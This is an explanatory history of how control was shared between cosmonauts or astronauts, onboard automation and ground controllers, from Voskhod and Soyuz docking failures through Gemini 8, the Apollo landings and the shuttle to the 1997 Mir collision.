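Voskhod 2 was a Vostok that Korolev's bureau had rebuilt for two men and a spacewalk. The designers doubted that anyone would need the manual controls, so they moved them to the left of the seats to make room for other equipment. Before the flight, the commander, Pavel Belyayev, asked Korolev whether he could try manual orientation. Korolev answered "under no circumstances", according to Belyayev's account, which Boris Chertok recalls in *Rockets and People Volume IV* (2011). Chertok was one of Korolev's deputies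 and helped lead the design of Soviet control systems.

Then the automatic system wrongly registered the orientation thrusters as faulty and shut them down. Without the right orientation, it would not fire the braking rocket. Ground control told Belyayev to orient the ship by hand. He took off his helmet and lay across both seats to reach the controls, while Alexei Leonov held him down to keep him from floating in front of the sight. They needed another 30 to 40 seconds to get back into their seats and balance the ship before firing the rocket. At orbital speed, that delay moves the landing point by roughly 230 to 310 kilometres. They came down in a forest and spent two nights in the snow.

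The investigators criticised the designers for the layout and the crew for breaking rules. They dropped both criticisms from the final report, one in exchange for the other.

On Soyuz 1, after several failures, Vladimir Komarov oriented his ship for the return using a method worked out during the flight. Gagarin asked a leading control designer what they would have done without a human on board. Then the parachute's automatic release failed, Komarov could not override it manually, and he died when the ship hit the ground. His death was a strong reason to question the lack of an override, though an override would have saved him only if the parachute could still have opened properly.

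By the time Georgiy Beregovoy flew Soyuz 3, two pairs of empty ships had docked automatically. Igla, a radio system that measured the distance and speed between two ships, was to bring him within about 200 metres of the empty Soyuz 2. He would then take over, in darkness, soon after his first launch. He had to look through a periscope and steer until four lights on Soyuz 2, two steady and two blinking, formed a straight line. He did not realise that his ship was upside down relative to Soyuz 2. Chertok reports that the automatic approach used 30 kilograms of propellant and that Beregovoy used more than 40 in two minutes, which left too little for another attempt.

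Many of the engineers blamed Beregovoy. Kamanin replied that if such an experienced test pilot could not dock the ships, the manual system was too complicated. The simulator had also differed from the real ship. Chertok came to agree that the designers shared the fault. He wrote that they had made a person the deciding part of the system in conditions that also made him its least reliable part. The test pilot Mark Gallay had warned them about this before the flight.

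Three months later the engineers set out to prove that their manual system worked. Mishin insisted on using it for Soyuz 4 and 5, although his minister wanted the automatic one. Vladimir Shatalov, who had practised 800 dockings on a simulator and had a day to get used to weightlessness, docked successfully in daylight. The better conditions probably helped, but Shatalov was also a different pilot with far more practice, so the two flights cannot show which change mattered most.

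Soyuz 8, also under Shatalov's command, was to dock with Soyuz 7, but Igla failed when the ships were about a kilometre apart. The crew asked permission to approach by hand. While they waited for an answer, the distance grew to three kilometres, too far for a manual approach. The next day they got close enough to see the other ship, but had no instrument to measure its distance or speed. According to Gerovitch, the crew took the blame. Chertok writes that the designers privately thought the cosmonauts were not to blame.

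Soyuz 15 showed the difference between cause and blame most clearly. When the ship was 350 metres from the Salyut 3 space station, Igla measured the distance as 20 kilometres and fired the engine to speed up. The ship passed within 40 metres of the station at 72 kilometres an hour. It avoided a collision only because the program for a distance of 20 kilometres included some sideways speed. Igla began another approach, which was also a near miss, before ground controllers switched it off. The crew proposed a manual attempt, but controllers refused because too little propellant remained.

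Engineers said that the cosmonauts should have recognised the fault at once. A ship travelling at 72 kilometres an hour covers 350 metres in about 17 seconds, so the crew had little time. The training staff answered that the fault was not on the list of emergencies that crews trained for. Chertok, who led the investigation, found that Igla had caused the failure. But Soyuz was due to dock with an American Apollo spacecraft the following year, and NASA wanted an explanation. The Soviet side blamed the crew for not shutting Igla down, and neither man flew again. Gerovitch argues that the designers had made the cosmonauts passive observers who were not ready to take over quickly. Fitts and his colleagues had warned against relying on people in this way in 1951.

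After this, crews took manual control at 200 to 300 metres from the station, but on Soyuz 25 the manual approach failed. Vladimir Kovalenok and Valeriy Ryumin were about a metre from the Salyut 6 station when they thought they saw its underside instead of the docking port, and turned away. They were actually facing the port, and their ship was two degrees out of line, within the acceptable limit of four. Their simulator had never shown them the port at more than one degree out of line. Further attempts used up the propellant for docking, and the ship drifted dangerously close to the station for several orbits. The cosmonauts received the Order of Lenin but not the usual title of Hero of the Soviet Union.

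These flights are good evidence for both sides. Belyayev and Komarov did what the automatic systems could not, but Beregovoy spoiled an approach that the automatic system had been handling well. The flights cannot show whether crews or automatic systems were more reliable overall, because most of them are known for their failures. Crews did not always take the blame. After another Igla fault ended the Soyuz 23 mission in 1976, the minister dismissed Igla's chief designer.

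### The crew and the ground

Gerovitch considers the ground's authority over the crew more important than the split between person and machine. Soviet designers built every critical system so that it could be controlled in three independent ways: automatically, by radio from the ground, or manually. But a cosmonaut needed permission from the ground for any critical action. Chertok wrote that complex spacecraft needed more human involvement, but he meant a collective of specialists, most of whom would be on Earth.

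Ground specialists had more data than the crew and knew the equipment better. On Soyuz 15 they stopped an approach that might have ended in a collision. But asking them took time, as the crew of Soyuz 8 found, and they could reach a ship only while it was in range of their radio stations. Soyuz 3 went out of range when it was about 40 metres from its target, so nobody on the ground could help Beregovoy with the lights.

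Ground control could fail without a cosmonaut involved. In May 1973 the Soviet Union launched an empty space station, and engineers changed its commands to make it orient itself with its more powerful thrusters. The exhaust disrupted its sensors, and the thrusters kept firing. In Chertok's account, a specialist at a tracking station in the Far East noticed the problem but had to report it by coded telegram. By the time the telegram got through, the station had flown round the Earth to the main control centre in Crimea. An analysis group there mistook the high fuel consumption for a computer error. Another specialist saw the real data, found the telephone dead, and ran to the control room in the next building. When the flight director ordered a shutdown, the station had been out of range for two minutes. It used up its propellant and fell from orbit 11 days after launch.

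Ponomareva criticised designers for counting only the reliability of the onboard equipment and leaving out the people on the ground. The loss of this station supports her criticism. Moving a decision to the ground can replace a cosmonaut's error with one made by someone on the ground, and it can add a delay.

### Obeying and improvising

Selection and training rewarded cosmonauts for carrying out programmed actions exactly, but in an emergency their superiors needed them to think for themselves. Gerovitch calls this the "paradox of disciplined initiative". His best example is Leonov's spacewalk on Voskhod 2, before the trouble with the landing. Leonov's suit swelled so much that he could not get back into the airlock. The rules required him to report the problem and wait for instructions. He had practised the spacewalk more than 150 times, but never this situation. Without asking anyone,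 he lowered the pressure in his suit until he could move properly, then climbed in head first, which was also against the rules.

On Soyuz 25, by contrast, the crew followed their training and turned away from a good approach. The crew of Soyuz 15 had learned to watch the automatic system, and officials punished them for not stepping in. In a memoir that Gerovitch quotes, Ponomareva listed "the ability to break rules" among the qualities a cosmonaut must have. She was a well-qualified engineer and pilot with excellent test results, and Gerovitch thinks her independence was probably one reason she never flew.

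Rule-breaking is easier to praise after it has worked. If Leonov had fainted at the lower pressure, investigators would probably have blamed the accident on his decision. Gerovitch suggests that the paradox reflects a contradiction in the Soviet approach to control in general. It could also arise wherever an organisation writes strict procedures for emergencies it cannot fully foresee.

### The designers' reply

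Chertok did not accept that the designers had automated too much. He admired fully automatic docking, and said that declining to copy the Americans had turned out to be "one of the strengths of Soviet cosmonautics". Three automatic dockings supported his view. Two pairs of uncrewed ships docked, one in October 1967 and the other in April 1968, and Soyuz 14 docked with Salyut 3 less than two months before Soyuz 15 failed to. Ponomareva wrote that none of the first Soviet tests completed a docking, but Chertok's record of the uncrewed pairs contradicts this.

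The critics' main complaint was that automation had delayed the Soviet program. In December 1968, as NASA prepared to send Apollo 8 around the Moon, Kamanin wrote in his diary that over-automation had put the Soviet Union two or three years behind. Ponomareva agreed, and compared Soyuz with Gemini, which the Americans developed at about the same time with far more manual control. Rival design bureaus had also divided the Soviet lunar effort and competed for resources, which may also have contributed to the delay.

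Ponomareva herself gives a good reason why the designers chose automation. They first conceived Soyuz as part of a lunar complex that needed five dockings in orbit, and four of these had to work without a pilot because the ships carrying them out had nobody on board. After Soyuz 25, planners made automatic docking the normal method and allowed the crew to take over only if the automatic system failed.

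Feoktistov also argued that a person who did nothing but control a spacecraft was "an unjustifiable luxury", and that automation would leave more time for research. This argument grew stronger once cosmonauts began to live on space stations. Valentin Lebedev, an engineer who became a cosmonaut, calculated that in a five-day week a crew of two spent 111 hours supporting themselves and had nine hours left for science.

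## How was control divided in the Moon landings?

NASA gave Gemini's two-person crews more to do by hand, mainly because Mercury's automatic equipment had caused so much trouble. Mercury used relays to trigger long sequences of events in order. James Chamberlin, the engineer who led the redesign, called this sequencing "the root of all evil". His 1961 design left most of it to the pilot and needed 60 relays instead of 220. Gemini also replaced Mercury's automatic escape tower with ejection seats. Chamberlin could consider them because the new rocket, the Titan II, burned propellants that he expected to explode less violently than those of the Atlas.

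The astronauts also wanted manual control. Gus Grissom pressed McDonnell, which built both Mercury and Gemini, for a pilot's spacecraft. Smithsonian Magazine's *Flying the Gusmobile* quotes his reason, that the astronauts "had to fly the beast". Tom Stafford lobbied for a hand controller for each crew member, according to Astronomy's *How Project Gemini changed spaceflight*. Chamberlin wanted manual control because it made the spacecraft simpler, and the astronauts wanted it because they were pilots, so there was less to argue about than in 1959.

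### The Gemini 8 emergency

Gemini 8 took off on 16 March 1966 to dock with an Agena, an uncrewed rocket stage already in orbit. Neil Armstrong commanded the mission, and David Scott flew with him. NASA's *Gemini Program Mission Report Gemini VIII* (1966) describes how people and computers shared the approach. For one important engine burn, the onboard computer calculated 25 feet per second of forward speed, ground control calculated 32, and the crew, using paper charts, calculated 34. The crew compared the three figures with their other readings, chose the computer's, and then docked by hand.

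Twenty-seven minutes later the joined craft began to roll and turn. The crew neither saw nor heard their own thrusters firing, so they blamed the Agena and switched off its control system. Armstrong stopped the motion with Gemini's thrusters, but it started again when he let go of the hand controller. He and Scott then separated from the Agena. Without the Agena's mass, Gemini turned faster, at about 300 degrees per second, nearly a full turn every second. The hand controller no longer seemed to work, probably because some circuit breakers had opened. The crew shut down the main thrusters and stopped the spin with a separate set meant for re-entry. They then traced the fault to one of Gemini's own thrusters, which a short circuit had kept firing.

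Astronauts spinning at that rate risk blacking out, so Armstrong and Scott may well have saved their own lives. But the recovery used about 75 per cent of the re-entry fuel, according to NASA, and the flight had to end after less than 11 hours instead of the planned three days. They lost the spacewalk, one of the mission's two main objectives, as well as further docking practice and eight of the ten experiments.

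The pilots' first diagnosis was wrong but reasonable. Time's *Space* pointed out that no instrument on board showed which thrusters were firing. Ground controllers could have identified the fault at once, but the spacecraft was between tracking stations. After the flight, NASA's investigators recommended giving crews an easy way to cut all power to the main thrusters, and telling them to do so first if the craft turned for no clear reason. As on Gordon Cooper's Mercury flight, the pilots could recover because they had a second set of controls that did not share the fault.

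To get home, the crew also had to load a re-entry program from magnetic tape into the onboard computer. The engineer Jack Ganssle jokes that the hero "had been redefined as a boot loader", the small program that loads a computer's other software.

### The computer that MIT designed

Apollo's crews depended on software far more than Gemini's. In August 1961, 76 days after President Kennedy committed the country to a Moon landing, MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory received the first major Apollo contract, for the guidance system, according to Draper Laboratory's *MIT's Role in Project Apollo*. The laboratory had worked on the Polaris missile and specialised in inertial guidance, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to track a vehicle's motion without any outside signal. Don Eyles, a programmer at the laboratory who wrote part of the landing software, recalls in *Tales from the Lunar Module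 Guidance Computer* (2004) that the laboratory's founder, Charles Stark Draper, volunteered to fly to the Moon himself.

The laboratory's plan for landing on the Moon started from automatic flight, as its missile work had. Allan Klumpp, who designed the landing equations, described the system in the title of a 1966 paper as "A Manually Retargeted Automatic Descent and Landing System". Mindell lists the paper in *Digital Apollo*, his 2008 history of the Apollo computer. The computer would fly the lander down, and the astronaut could change the landing point.

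But the laboratory still meant to give the astronaut something to do. In *Man-Machine Simulations for the Apollo Navigation, Guidance, and Control System*, Nevins, Woodin and Metzinger made fun of both fully automatic and fully manual spacecraft. In a fully automatic one, they wrote, the astronaut would travel in a "life-maintaining cocoon" and the only real problem would be keeping him entertained. In a fully manual one, he would get a rocket, a big window, a control stick and some charts. They doubted that he could find a path to the Moon and back this way on a limited supply of fuel.

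Nevins and his colleagues preferred a "manually aided" system. To navigate, for example, an astronaut found a star and a landmark on the Earth or Moon through a sextant, lined up one on top of the other and marked the moment. The computer recorded the time and angle, compared the angle with its prediction, and corrected its estimate of the spacecraft's position and speed. Equipment that could recognise landmarks by itself would have been heavy and complicated, which was the same kind of argument Boynton had made for Mercury's pilots. But Nevins and his colleagues also described monitoring the computer as the astronaut's "major role", and Fitts and colleagues had thought people were bad at monitoring.

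David Scott helped to represent the astronauts in this work. He had a graduate degree from MIT, joined NASA in 1963 and later flew on Gemini 8. In his 1982 talk *The Apollo Guidance Computer*, Scott recalled "great debates" about how a pilot should communicate with a computer. The answer was a keyboard on which two-digit numbers stood for verbs and nouns. With verb 57, for instance, an astronaut told the computer to start using the landing radar. People also argued about a button marked "proceed", which made the computer carry out the next step. Many worried that there was no second button to confirm the choice.

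Other, smaller changes made the system easier for pilots to use. The computer calculated in metric units but displayed its results in feet, which the astronauts preferred. The programmers also renamed some of the radar settings after crews commented on them. NASA dropped an early plan for astronauts to repair equipment in flight, although MIT had already set up a course for it. Scott said learning to operate the equipment was hard enough.

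The astronauts sometimes asked for more automation. Before Apollo 9, which tested the spacecraft in Earth orbit in 1969, Scott needed to keep four fixed cameras pointed straight down. Simulations showed that nobody could turn the spacecraft accurately enough by hand. About two weeks before launch, he telephoned MIT to ask whether the computer could do it, and the programmers wrote the software within a couple of days. On the same flight, Scott steered by hand during a burn of the main engine, which he called one of the fun things he got to do. The computer calculated the readings he followed, and a digital autopilot interpreted his stick commands. Mercury also had fly-by-wire control, but without a computer interpreting the stick.

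### How the lunar module came down

Two astronauts descended to the Moon in the lunar module while a third stayed in orbit. The lander's computer ran numbered programs during the descent. Program 63, or P63, began about 50,000 feet up and slowed the lander for roughly eight minutes by firing its engine forward. The computer steered and controlled the throttle. A radar measured the lander's height and speed, but the computer did not use these measurements until the crew and ground control had approved them.

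At about 7,400 feet, the computer switched to program P64. The lander tilted so that the astronauts could see the ground ahead, and the computer displayed an angle. By looking through the mark for that angle on his window's scale, the commander could see where the lander would come down if he did nothing. He could move the landing point by nudging his hand controller, and the computer would fly to the new one.

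For the last part of the descent the commander had three choices, which NASA lists as all automatic, automatic throttle and all manual.

| Program | What the computer does | What the commander does |
|---|---|---|
| P65 | Steers the lander and works the throttle | Watches |
| P66 | Works the throttle to hold the chosen rate of descent, and fires the thrusters to carry out stick commands | Tilts the lander with the stick, and sets the rate of descent with a switch |
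| P67 | Fires the thrusters to carry out stick commands | Tilts the lander with the stick, and works the throttle by hand |

In P66, each flick of the switch changed the rate of descent by one foot per second. The commander controlled sideways movement by tilting the lander, so that part of the engine's thrust pushed it across the ground. When he let go of the stick, the computer held the lander at its current angle.

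NASA's guidance checklist for Apollo 12 set out all three options. Even in the automatic landing, the crew had to press a button to stop the engine when a light showed that the probes under the lander had touched the surface.

The programmers later removed P67. Eyles explained in *LGC Astronaut Interfaces During Landing Luminary 1C*, a guide for crews, that a new display would help a pilot who still needed to work the throttle by hand. The programmers also made P66 more automatic. Klumpp's report on the system, *Apollo Lunar-Descent Guidance*, described a final phase that started automatically at the end of the approach unless the commander started it sooner. If he then set the autopilot to automatic, the computer would cancel any sideways drift and bring the lander straight down.

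### Armstrong's landing

Eyles's account of Apollo 11, which draws on the flight data and Armstrong's debriefing, contradicts both parts of a popular story, that the computer failed during the descent on 20 July 1969 and that Armstrong switched it off and landed by himself. WorldCat's *Digital Apollo*, a library catalogue's summary of Mindell's book, comes close to this story when it describes all six landing commanders as having "seized control from the computer". Cool Hunting's *Digital Apollo* says Armstrong took over in response to an alarm.

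The five alarms meant that the computer had too much to do. Every two seconds it had to read its motion sensors, work out where the lander was, and adjust the engine. It normally had some time to spare, but the margin fell to about 10 per cent when Buzz Aldrin, Armstrong's crewmate, called up an extra display. Meanwhile, a mismatch between two electrical signals was making the computer count movements of a radar antenna that was still, which used up about 13 per cent of its time. Unfinished calculations piled up until there was nowhere to store another one.

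The computer then sounded an alarm and restarted. Its programmers had designed the software to restart in the middle of a landing, keeping the essential calculations and dropping the rest. The astronauts could not tell from the code on their display whether it was safe to go on. Steve Bales, a 26-year-old guidance officer in Houston, had to decide. He had recently taken part in a review that concluded this alarm was acceptable unless it came too often or the lander strayed from its path. With advice from specialists in a back room, Bales said "go", and he said it again after each later alarm.

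Three of the alarms came within about 40 seconds in P64, when Armstrong would normally have been studying the ground. He said afterwards that the crew had been concentrating on "clearing the program alarms" and on whether they could continue. When he looked out, he saw that the lander was heading for the near side of a large crater, where big rocks covered much of the surface. He decided he could not stop short of it, so at about 650 feet he took manual control of the lander's angle and kept up its forward speed to pass over the rocks. At about 430 feet he switched to P66, and he landed two minutes and 20 seconds later.

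Armstrong therefore took over because of the rocks. The alarms contributed indirectly. If they had not distracted him, he might have noticed the rocks sooner and moved the landing point in P64, although he had said before the flight that he did not plan to use that feature. The mode he switched to, P66, also happened to need less calculation than P64, and there were no more alarms.

Armstrong never switched the computer off. He decided where to land and how fast to descend, and the computer worked out the thrust and fired the thrusters to carry out his decisions. I-Connect007's *Behind the Scenes of the Apollo Mission at MIT* notes that partial manual control had always been planned, and says the computer stayed in "ultimate control", a phrase that is misleading if control means authority.

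### The other five landings

Charles Conrad landed Apollo 12 in November 1969, and Alan Shepard, Scott, John Young and Eugene Cernan landed Apollo 14 to 17 in 1971 and 1972. They all used P66 for the final descent, as Armstrong had. People asked Scott many times whether the computer could have landed by itself. He thought it could, but said that "nobody ever did it".

The landings became more accurate, largely because of work by programmers and ground controllers. Armstrong had come in too far along his track, and the computer lacked the information to correct this. For Apollo 12, the programmers let the crew type in a correction to the lander's position, based on radio tracking from Earth. Conrad and Alan Bean landed within an easy walk of Surveyor 3, an uncrewed probe that had been on the Moon since April 1967. For the last three missions, which went to rougher ground, the programmers gave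 the computer a model of the terrain under the approach so that it could allow for hills and valleys in its radar readings.

Scott enjoyed the descent-rate switch. He said the steadily falling numbers sounded to people on Earth like the work of a pilot who was very precise with the throttle, but the computer was controlling it. He still had to land on uneven ground that blowing dust largely hid, and the lander came to rest tilted about 11 degrees. He had to stop the engine as soon as the contact light came on, because his mission's longer nozzle could burst if the engine was still firing close to the ground. The "proceed", "engine stop" and "abort" buttons were close together and all the same size. Nobody ever pressed the wrong one, which Scott attributed partly to luck.

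### Apollo 13 and Apollo 14

Apollo 13 never attempted its landing because an oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon in April 1970, leaving the main spacecraft with very little power. The crew used the lunar module as a lifeboat and fired its engine to get home. Scott had been on Apollo 9 when its crew first tried pushing both craft with the lunar module's engine, using software that MIT had written beforehand.

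The lander's computer controlled the biggest of these burns. Afterwards the crew switched it off to save power, so they had to make a later course correction by hand. Ground control worked out the direction and length of that burn. James Lovell and Fred Haise kept the Earth lined up in a sight in the window while Jack Swigert timed the 14-second burn on his watch. Scott thought the crew could in theory have come home using only the lander's small backup computer and manual flying, but that it would have been "very marginal".

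On Apollo 14, in February 1971, the lander's abort switch, which was meant to protect the crew, was sending a false signal before the descent. If the computer had received that signal during the landing, it would have broken off the descent and sent Shepard and Edgar Mitchell back to orbit. Eyles had written the code that checked the switch. He devised a way to change a few numbers in the computer's memory so that the code would behave as if an abort were already in progress and ignore the switch. Controllers radioed the procedure to the crew, who entered its 61 keystrokes without a mistake.

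A manual override works only if the machine can distinguish a person's command from a signal sent by a faulty wire, and the Apollo 14 computer could not. The astronauts could not have written the fix themselves, and nobody on Earth could throw switches in the cabin or watch what happened there. The programmers kept the idea, and for Apollo 17 Eyles tested short pieces of code that a crew could add during the flight to deal with certain other faults.

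### Would an automatic landing have worked?

No crew let the computer fly all the way to the surface, so there is no direct evidence of whether it could have landed safely. Five of the seven Surveyor probes had landed automatically by early 1968, which shows that a machine could reach the Moon's surface safely. But neither the Surveyors nor the lunar module's computer could detect boulders. The module's radar measured height and speed, not whether the ground was smooth. Scott recognised that a lander could carry a much larger payload without astronauts.

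An automatic landing would have been a considerable risk on Apollo 11. If Armstrong had done nothing, the lander would have come down among the rocks, where it might have tipped over or damaged its engine. The computer overload was also dangerous because, as Klumpp later discovered, an unfinished calculation could sometimes resume at the wrong moment and send the autopilot a bad steering command. Eyles warned later crews in *LGC Astronaut Interfaces During Landing Luminary 1D* that overload alarms might be followed by swings in the lander's angle that could make it impossible to continue.

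The software had also failed an earlier test in January 1968, when NASA flew a lunar module without a crew in Earth orbit. Shortly before launch, engineers had decided to open a fuel valve later than usual, which made the engine slower to build up thrust, but nobody told the programmers. The computer registered an engine failure and shut the engine down, and ground control had to take over. An astronaut on board might have restarted the engine, but the software could also have avoided the shutdown if the programmers had known about the change.

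The later landings are harder to judge, because the programmers had fixed the overload and the computer had better information about the lander's position. At a site with few boulders, the automatic mode would probably have worked. A commander who saw a hazard could also have moved the landing point and let the computer fly there.

### Mindell's explanation

Mindell's *Digital Apollo* is the best-known attempt to explain why the commanders flew the last few hundred feet themselves. *Apollo Lunar Landing Experience Report*, a NASA presentation (Eppler, 2023), calls it the best source on how Apollo's crews and machines worked together. According to a review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Mindell distinguishes between pilots as "chauffeurs", who guide a vehicle without being much involved in its flight, and as "airmen", who control it and share in the experience of flying. Pilots'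 sense of who they were depended on a balance between stability and control. A very stable aircraft takes little skill to fly, so pilots wanted aircraft that still required their skill.

Mindell argues that software changed this old dispute. According to the review, much of the bargaining in Apollo was among the people who developed the different parts of the system, and their decisions settled in advance what the astronaut could do. Cool Hunting quotes Mindell as asking, "in a world of intelligent machines, who is in control?" He says he wants to improve the debate between people and machines, not take a side in it.

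Scott's talk supports the part of this argument about identity. He said "we all felt" that you had to have your hands on the stick. He liked and believed in computers, but said "it ain't going to land me on the moon". If something went wrong, he wanted it to be his mistake, not the computer's. He admitted that he was "probably fooling" himself, because the stick worked through the computer anyway.

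But Scott also had a practical reason to fly manually. He thought a pilot near the ground would not have time to notice a fault, take over and correct it, so it was safer to be flying already. This is a good argument, but it is weaker if the fault is in the computer itself, since that could disable the hand controller too. Scott believed a pilot could probably still have regained control of the lander, because the hand controller had a separate way of commanding the thrusters.

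The terrain gives a more limited reason for manual control. Boulders and slopes meant that a person had to choose the landing place, but the commander could do that in P64 while the computer flew. Dust was a reason to let the computer fly, because near the surface the engine blew out a moving sheet of it that made it hard to see whether the lander was drifting. Armstrong described his control movements at this point as "possibly spastic". According to a technical description quoted in *LM Descent to Moon Part 6 Programming* (2016), a pilot cannot cancel sideways drift by eye in such conditions, but the later version of P66 could do it automatically.

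John Young suggested combining manual and automatic control. The computer would continually show the commander where the lander would come to a hover if he switched the autopilot to automatic at that moment. He could fly by hand until he saw a good spot, then let the computer take the lander there. The programmers built this system, and it produced very precise landings in simulators at Cape Canaveral. NASA never flew it, because by then few missions remained and managers did not want major changes to the landing software.

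All six commanders took over, though they landed at six different places. If each had only been reacting to hazards, at least one might have found a clear site and let the computer land. This suggests that they had decided to take over before they saw the ground. Mindell's account of pilots' identity could explain that decision, but so could the fact that they had all practised the same procedure and may have shared Scott's worry about taking over too late.

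The astronauts were willing to automate some tasks, however. They let the computer work the throttle on every landing, and Scott called the descent-rate switch "a really nice way to land". He had also asked MIT to automate the pointing of his cameras. The commanders seem to have cared most about choosing where to land and holding the stick, and much less about how many calculations came between the stick and the thrusters.

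Some readers have wondered whether Mindell favours the engineers. Spitzmiller, in *Book Review*, for the National Space Society, finds hints of a slight bias towards the machine. Mindell also teaches at MIT, whose laboratory is central to his story. But a discovery that Eyles and his colleagues made only after Apollo 12 strongly supports his point about software.

The lander's engine responded to the throttle after a short delay, which the software had to allow for. The official specification gave the delay as 0.3 seconds, but Eyles used 0.2 because that seemed to be enough in simulations. The engine's makers had improved it without updating the specification, and the real delay was about 0.075 seconds. The software therefore overcorrected, and on the first two landings the thrust rose and fell by about 25 per cent in the final phase. The commanders' steering helped to set this off, because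 the motion sensors were some four feet in front of the lander's centre of mass and registered a false vertical movement when the commander tilted the lander.

Klumpp's analysis showed that the official figure of 0.3 seconds would have been worse, making the engine swing between its lowest and highest thrust. Eyles believes that Armstrong would then have had to abort. Steering manually in P66 would not have prevented the swings, because the computer controlled the throttle in that mode too. Eyles has invited someone with no personal stake to check the mathematics.

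## What have astronaut interventions achieved since Apollo?

Skylab, the first American space station, lost a protective shield and one of its two main solar wings during its launch in May 1973, and the other wing jammed. The first crew put up a sunshade and freed the jammed wing on a spacewalk. North put this repair on the same list of in-flight failures as Cooper's re-entry. But that list contains only rescues, because it covers only failures that needed a pilot. A fair record would also include the times when people did harm and the times when automatic systems managed without them.

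| Case | Who or what had control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle STS-3, March 1982 | Computer, then the commander close to the ground | Awkward but safe landing |
| Buran, the Soviet shuttle, November 1988 | Computer, with nobody aboard | Safe landing |
| Soyuz TM-25, February 1997 | Computer, then the commander for the last few metres | Docked with the Mir station |
| Progress cargo ship at Mir, June 1997 | Mir's commander, by remote control | Collision |
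| SpaceX's Crew Dragon, from 2020 | Computer, apart from planned manual tests | Twelve crewed missions completed |
| Boeing's Starliner, arrival, June 2024 | Computer, crew and ground control | Docked after five thrusters failed |
| Starliner, return, September 2024 | Computer, with nobody aboard | Landed after another thruster failed |
| Artemis II, April 2026 | Crew, in planned tests | Handled well |

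### Why pilots landed the shuttle by hand

The space shuttle returned as a glider, so it had only one chance to land. *Space Shuttle autoland design* describes its automatic landing system, which started at 10,000 feet, controlled the shuttle's energy with the speedbrake and steered by banking. The system followed a 19-degree slope, about six times as steep as an airliner's, down to 2,000 feet, then levelled off to 1.5 degrees before the final flare, in which the nose comes up to soften the touchdown. The path was close to the one a pilot would fly, which made it safer for a pilot to take over partway.

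NASA tested only part of this system in flight. On the second shuttle mission, in 1981, the crew left automatic control on for much of the glide towards the runway, and the system corrected the approach after the shuttle got too low or slow. On the third, STS-3, Jack Lousma left automatic control on until a planned takeover at 125 feet. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1992) records that the shuttle was on the right path at that moment, but the pilot had trouble getting "into the loop" and "an uncomfortable situation developed". AmericaSpace's *‘Just Unreal What It Had Done’* (2017) puts the takeover at 500 feet, and adds that Lousma was one of the few shuttle pilots who had never been test pilots. His background may not have mattered much, since NASA thought any pilot might struggle to take over during the flare.

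A pilot could conclude from the flight that he should take over much earlier, which was David Scott's reason for flying the lunar module by hand, while an engineer could conclude that the computer should finish the landing. In the copy of its lesson that SpaceRef published, NASA favoured the engineer's conclusion. It predicted "significant risk reduction" from fully developing and certifying automatic landing, and recommended a detailed test through touchdown and the roll along the runway. NASA had planned a fuller test for STS-53 in December 1992, but cancelled it.

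Without that test, the first fully automatic landing would have had a crew aboard. Commanders were also well prepared to land by hand, since each had flown about a thousand practice approaches in a business jet that NASA had modified to descend like the shuttle. The main argument for automatic landing was that weeks of weightlessness on longer missions might leave a commander in poor condition to land. Astronauts landed the shuttle by hand all 133 times. Two crews died, when Challenger broke up during launch in 1986 and Columbia during re-entry in 2003, and no skill at the controls could have saved them.

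Even a perfect automatic landing would have needed someone aboard to lower the wheels, because the computer could not. There was a good reason for this, since the crew could not raise the landing gear again in flight, and if it came down in orbit or early in re-entry it would open a gap in the heat protection. The arrangement also made the crew indispensable, though that does not show that pilots asked for it for that reason.

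After the Columbia accident, NASA wanted a way to bring back a damaged shuttle while its crew sheltered on the International Space Station. Engineers made a 28-foot cable that connected the cockpit switches to equipment the ground could command, so that controllers could lower the landing gear by radio. Shuttles first carried the cable in 2006, and NASA never had to use it. The landing gear had therefore been a smaller obstacle to uncrewed flight than it had seemed, but an uncrewed landing would still have relied on an automatic system that had never flown a shuttle all the way to the runway.

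The Soviet Union had already shown that a winged spacecraft could land itself. On 15 November 1988 Buran, which looked much like the American shuttle, orbited the Earth twice with nobody aboard and landed at Baikonur in a strong crosswind, a few metres from the centre of the runway. To lose excess energy on the way down, it made a wide turn that controllers had thought unlikely. A pilot who did not understand the turn might have been tempted to stop it. Buran never flew again, so its single flight could not establish how reliable the automatic system was.

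### The collision at Mir

Vasily Tsibliyev, a former military jet pilot, commanded Mir in the first half of 1997. Spacefacts' *Resident Crews of the Mir* reports that at the start of the mission his Soyuz drifted slightly out of line during an automatic approach, within metres of the station, and he docked it by hand. On 25 June he was steering an uncrewed Progress cargo ship towards Mir when it hit the station and punctured its Spektr module.

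Progress cargo ships normally docked automatically, using a radar system called Kurs. The backup, Toru, let a cosmonaut inside Mir steer the ship with hand controllers while watching pictures from its camera. *Collision in Space*, a study from NASA's Ames Research Center, says ground controllers wanted to test Toru at long range because of the cost of Kurs. Each Progress flight used up one set, and the Russians faced a 400 per cent rise in the price of the system, which came from newly independent Ukraine. NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision* also gives cost as the reason for the switch to manual docking.

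Cosmonauts had previously used Toru only within about 200 metres of the station. In March 1997 controllers had Tsibliyev take over at eight kilometres, but his screen showed no picture. He broke off the approach and avoided a collision using what the crew could see through the windows. The crew's guesses of how close the ship came ranged from 30 to 200 metres. Investigators thought the Kurs radar might have interfered with the video signal, so controllers switched it off for the June test, which also left Tsibliyev without measurements of distance and speed.

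He had to judge both from the size of the station on a grid over the television picture. The cargo ship approached from above, so Mir appeared in poor contrast against moving clouds. According to the Ames study, a person watching such a picture can at best notice a change in speed of about 5 per cent, and he would have done much worse on this screen. The crew also had a hand-held laser for measuring distance, but they could not see the ship from a window when they needed to.

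When Tsibliyev took control, the ship was approaching at about 6.5 metres per second instead of the planned 5. Controllers had also told him to save fuel for later, which gave him a reason not to brake early. He realised how fast the ship was going only when it was about 250 metres from the station, a minute before impact. It covered that distance at an average of about 4 metres per second. A cautious American rule of thumb limits speed per second to a thousandth of the remaining distance, which would have allowed 0.25 metres per second at that point. Tsibliyev braked and tried to steer underneath the station, but the ship struck it at about 3 metres per second. Later simulations showed that in many cases the ship would have missed if he had done nothing.

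Tsibliyev was among the best Toru operators, but he had last practised on a simulator four months earlier, and there was none aboard Mir. Since then the crew had dealt with a fire, coolant leaks and repeated breakdowns, and he had had two days of rest. Cosmonauts also earned bonuses for completing planned tasks, and he had already failed to dock one cargo ship, so he had a financial reason to keep going when he should perhaps have stopped.

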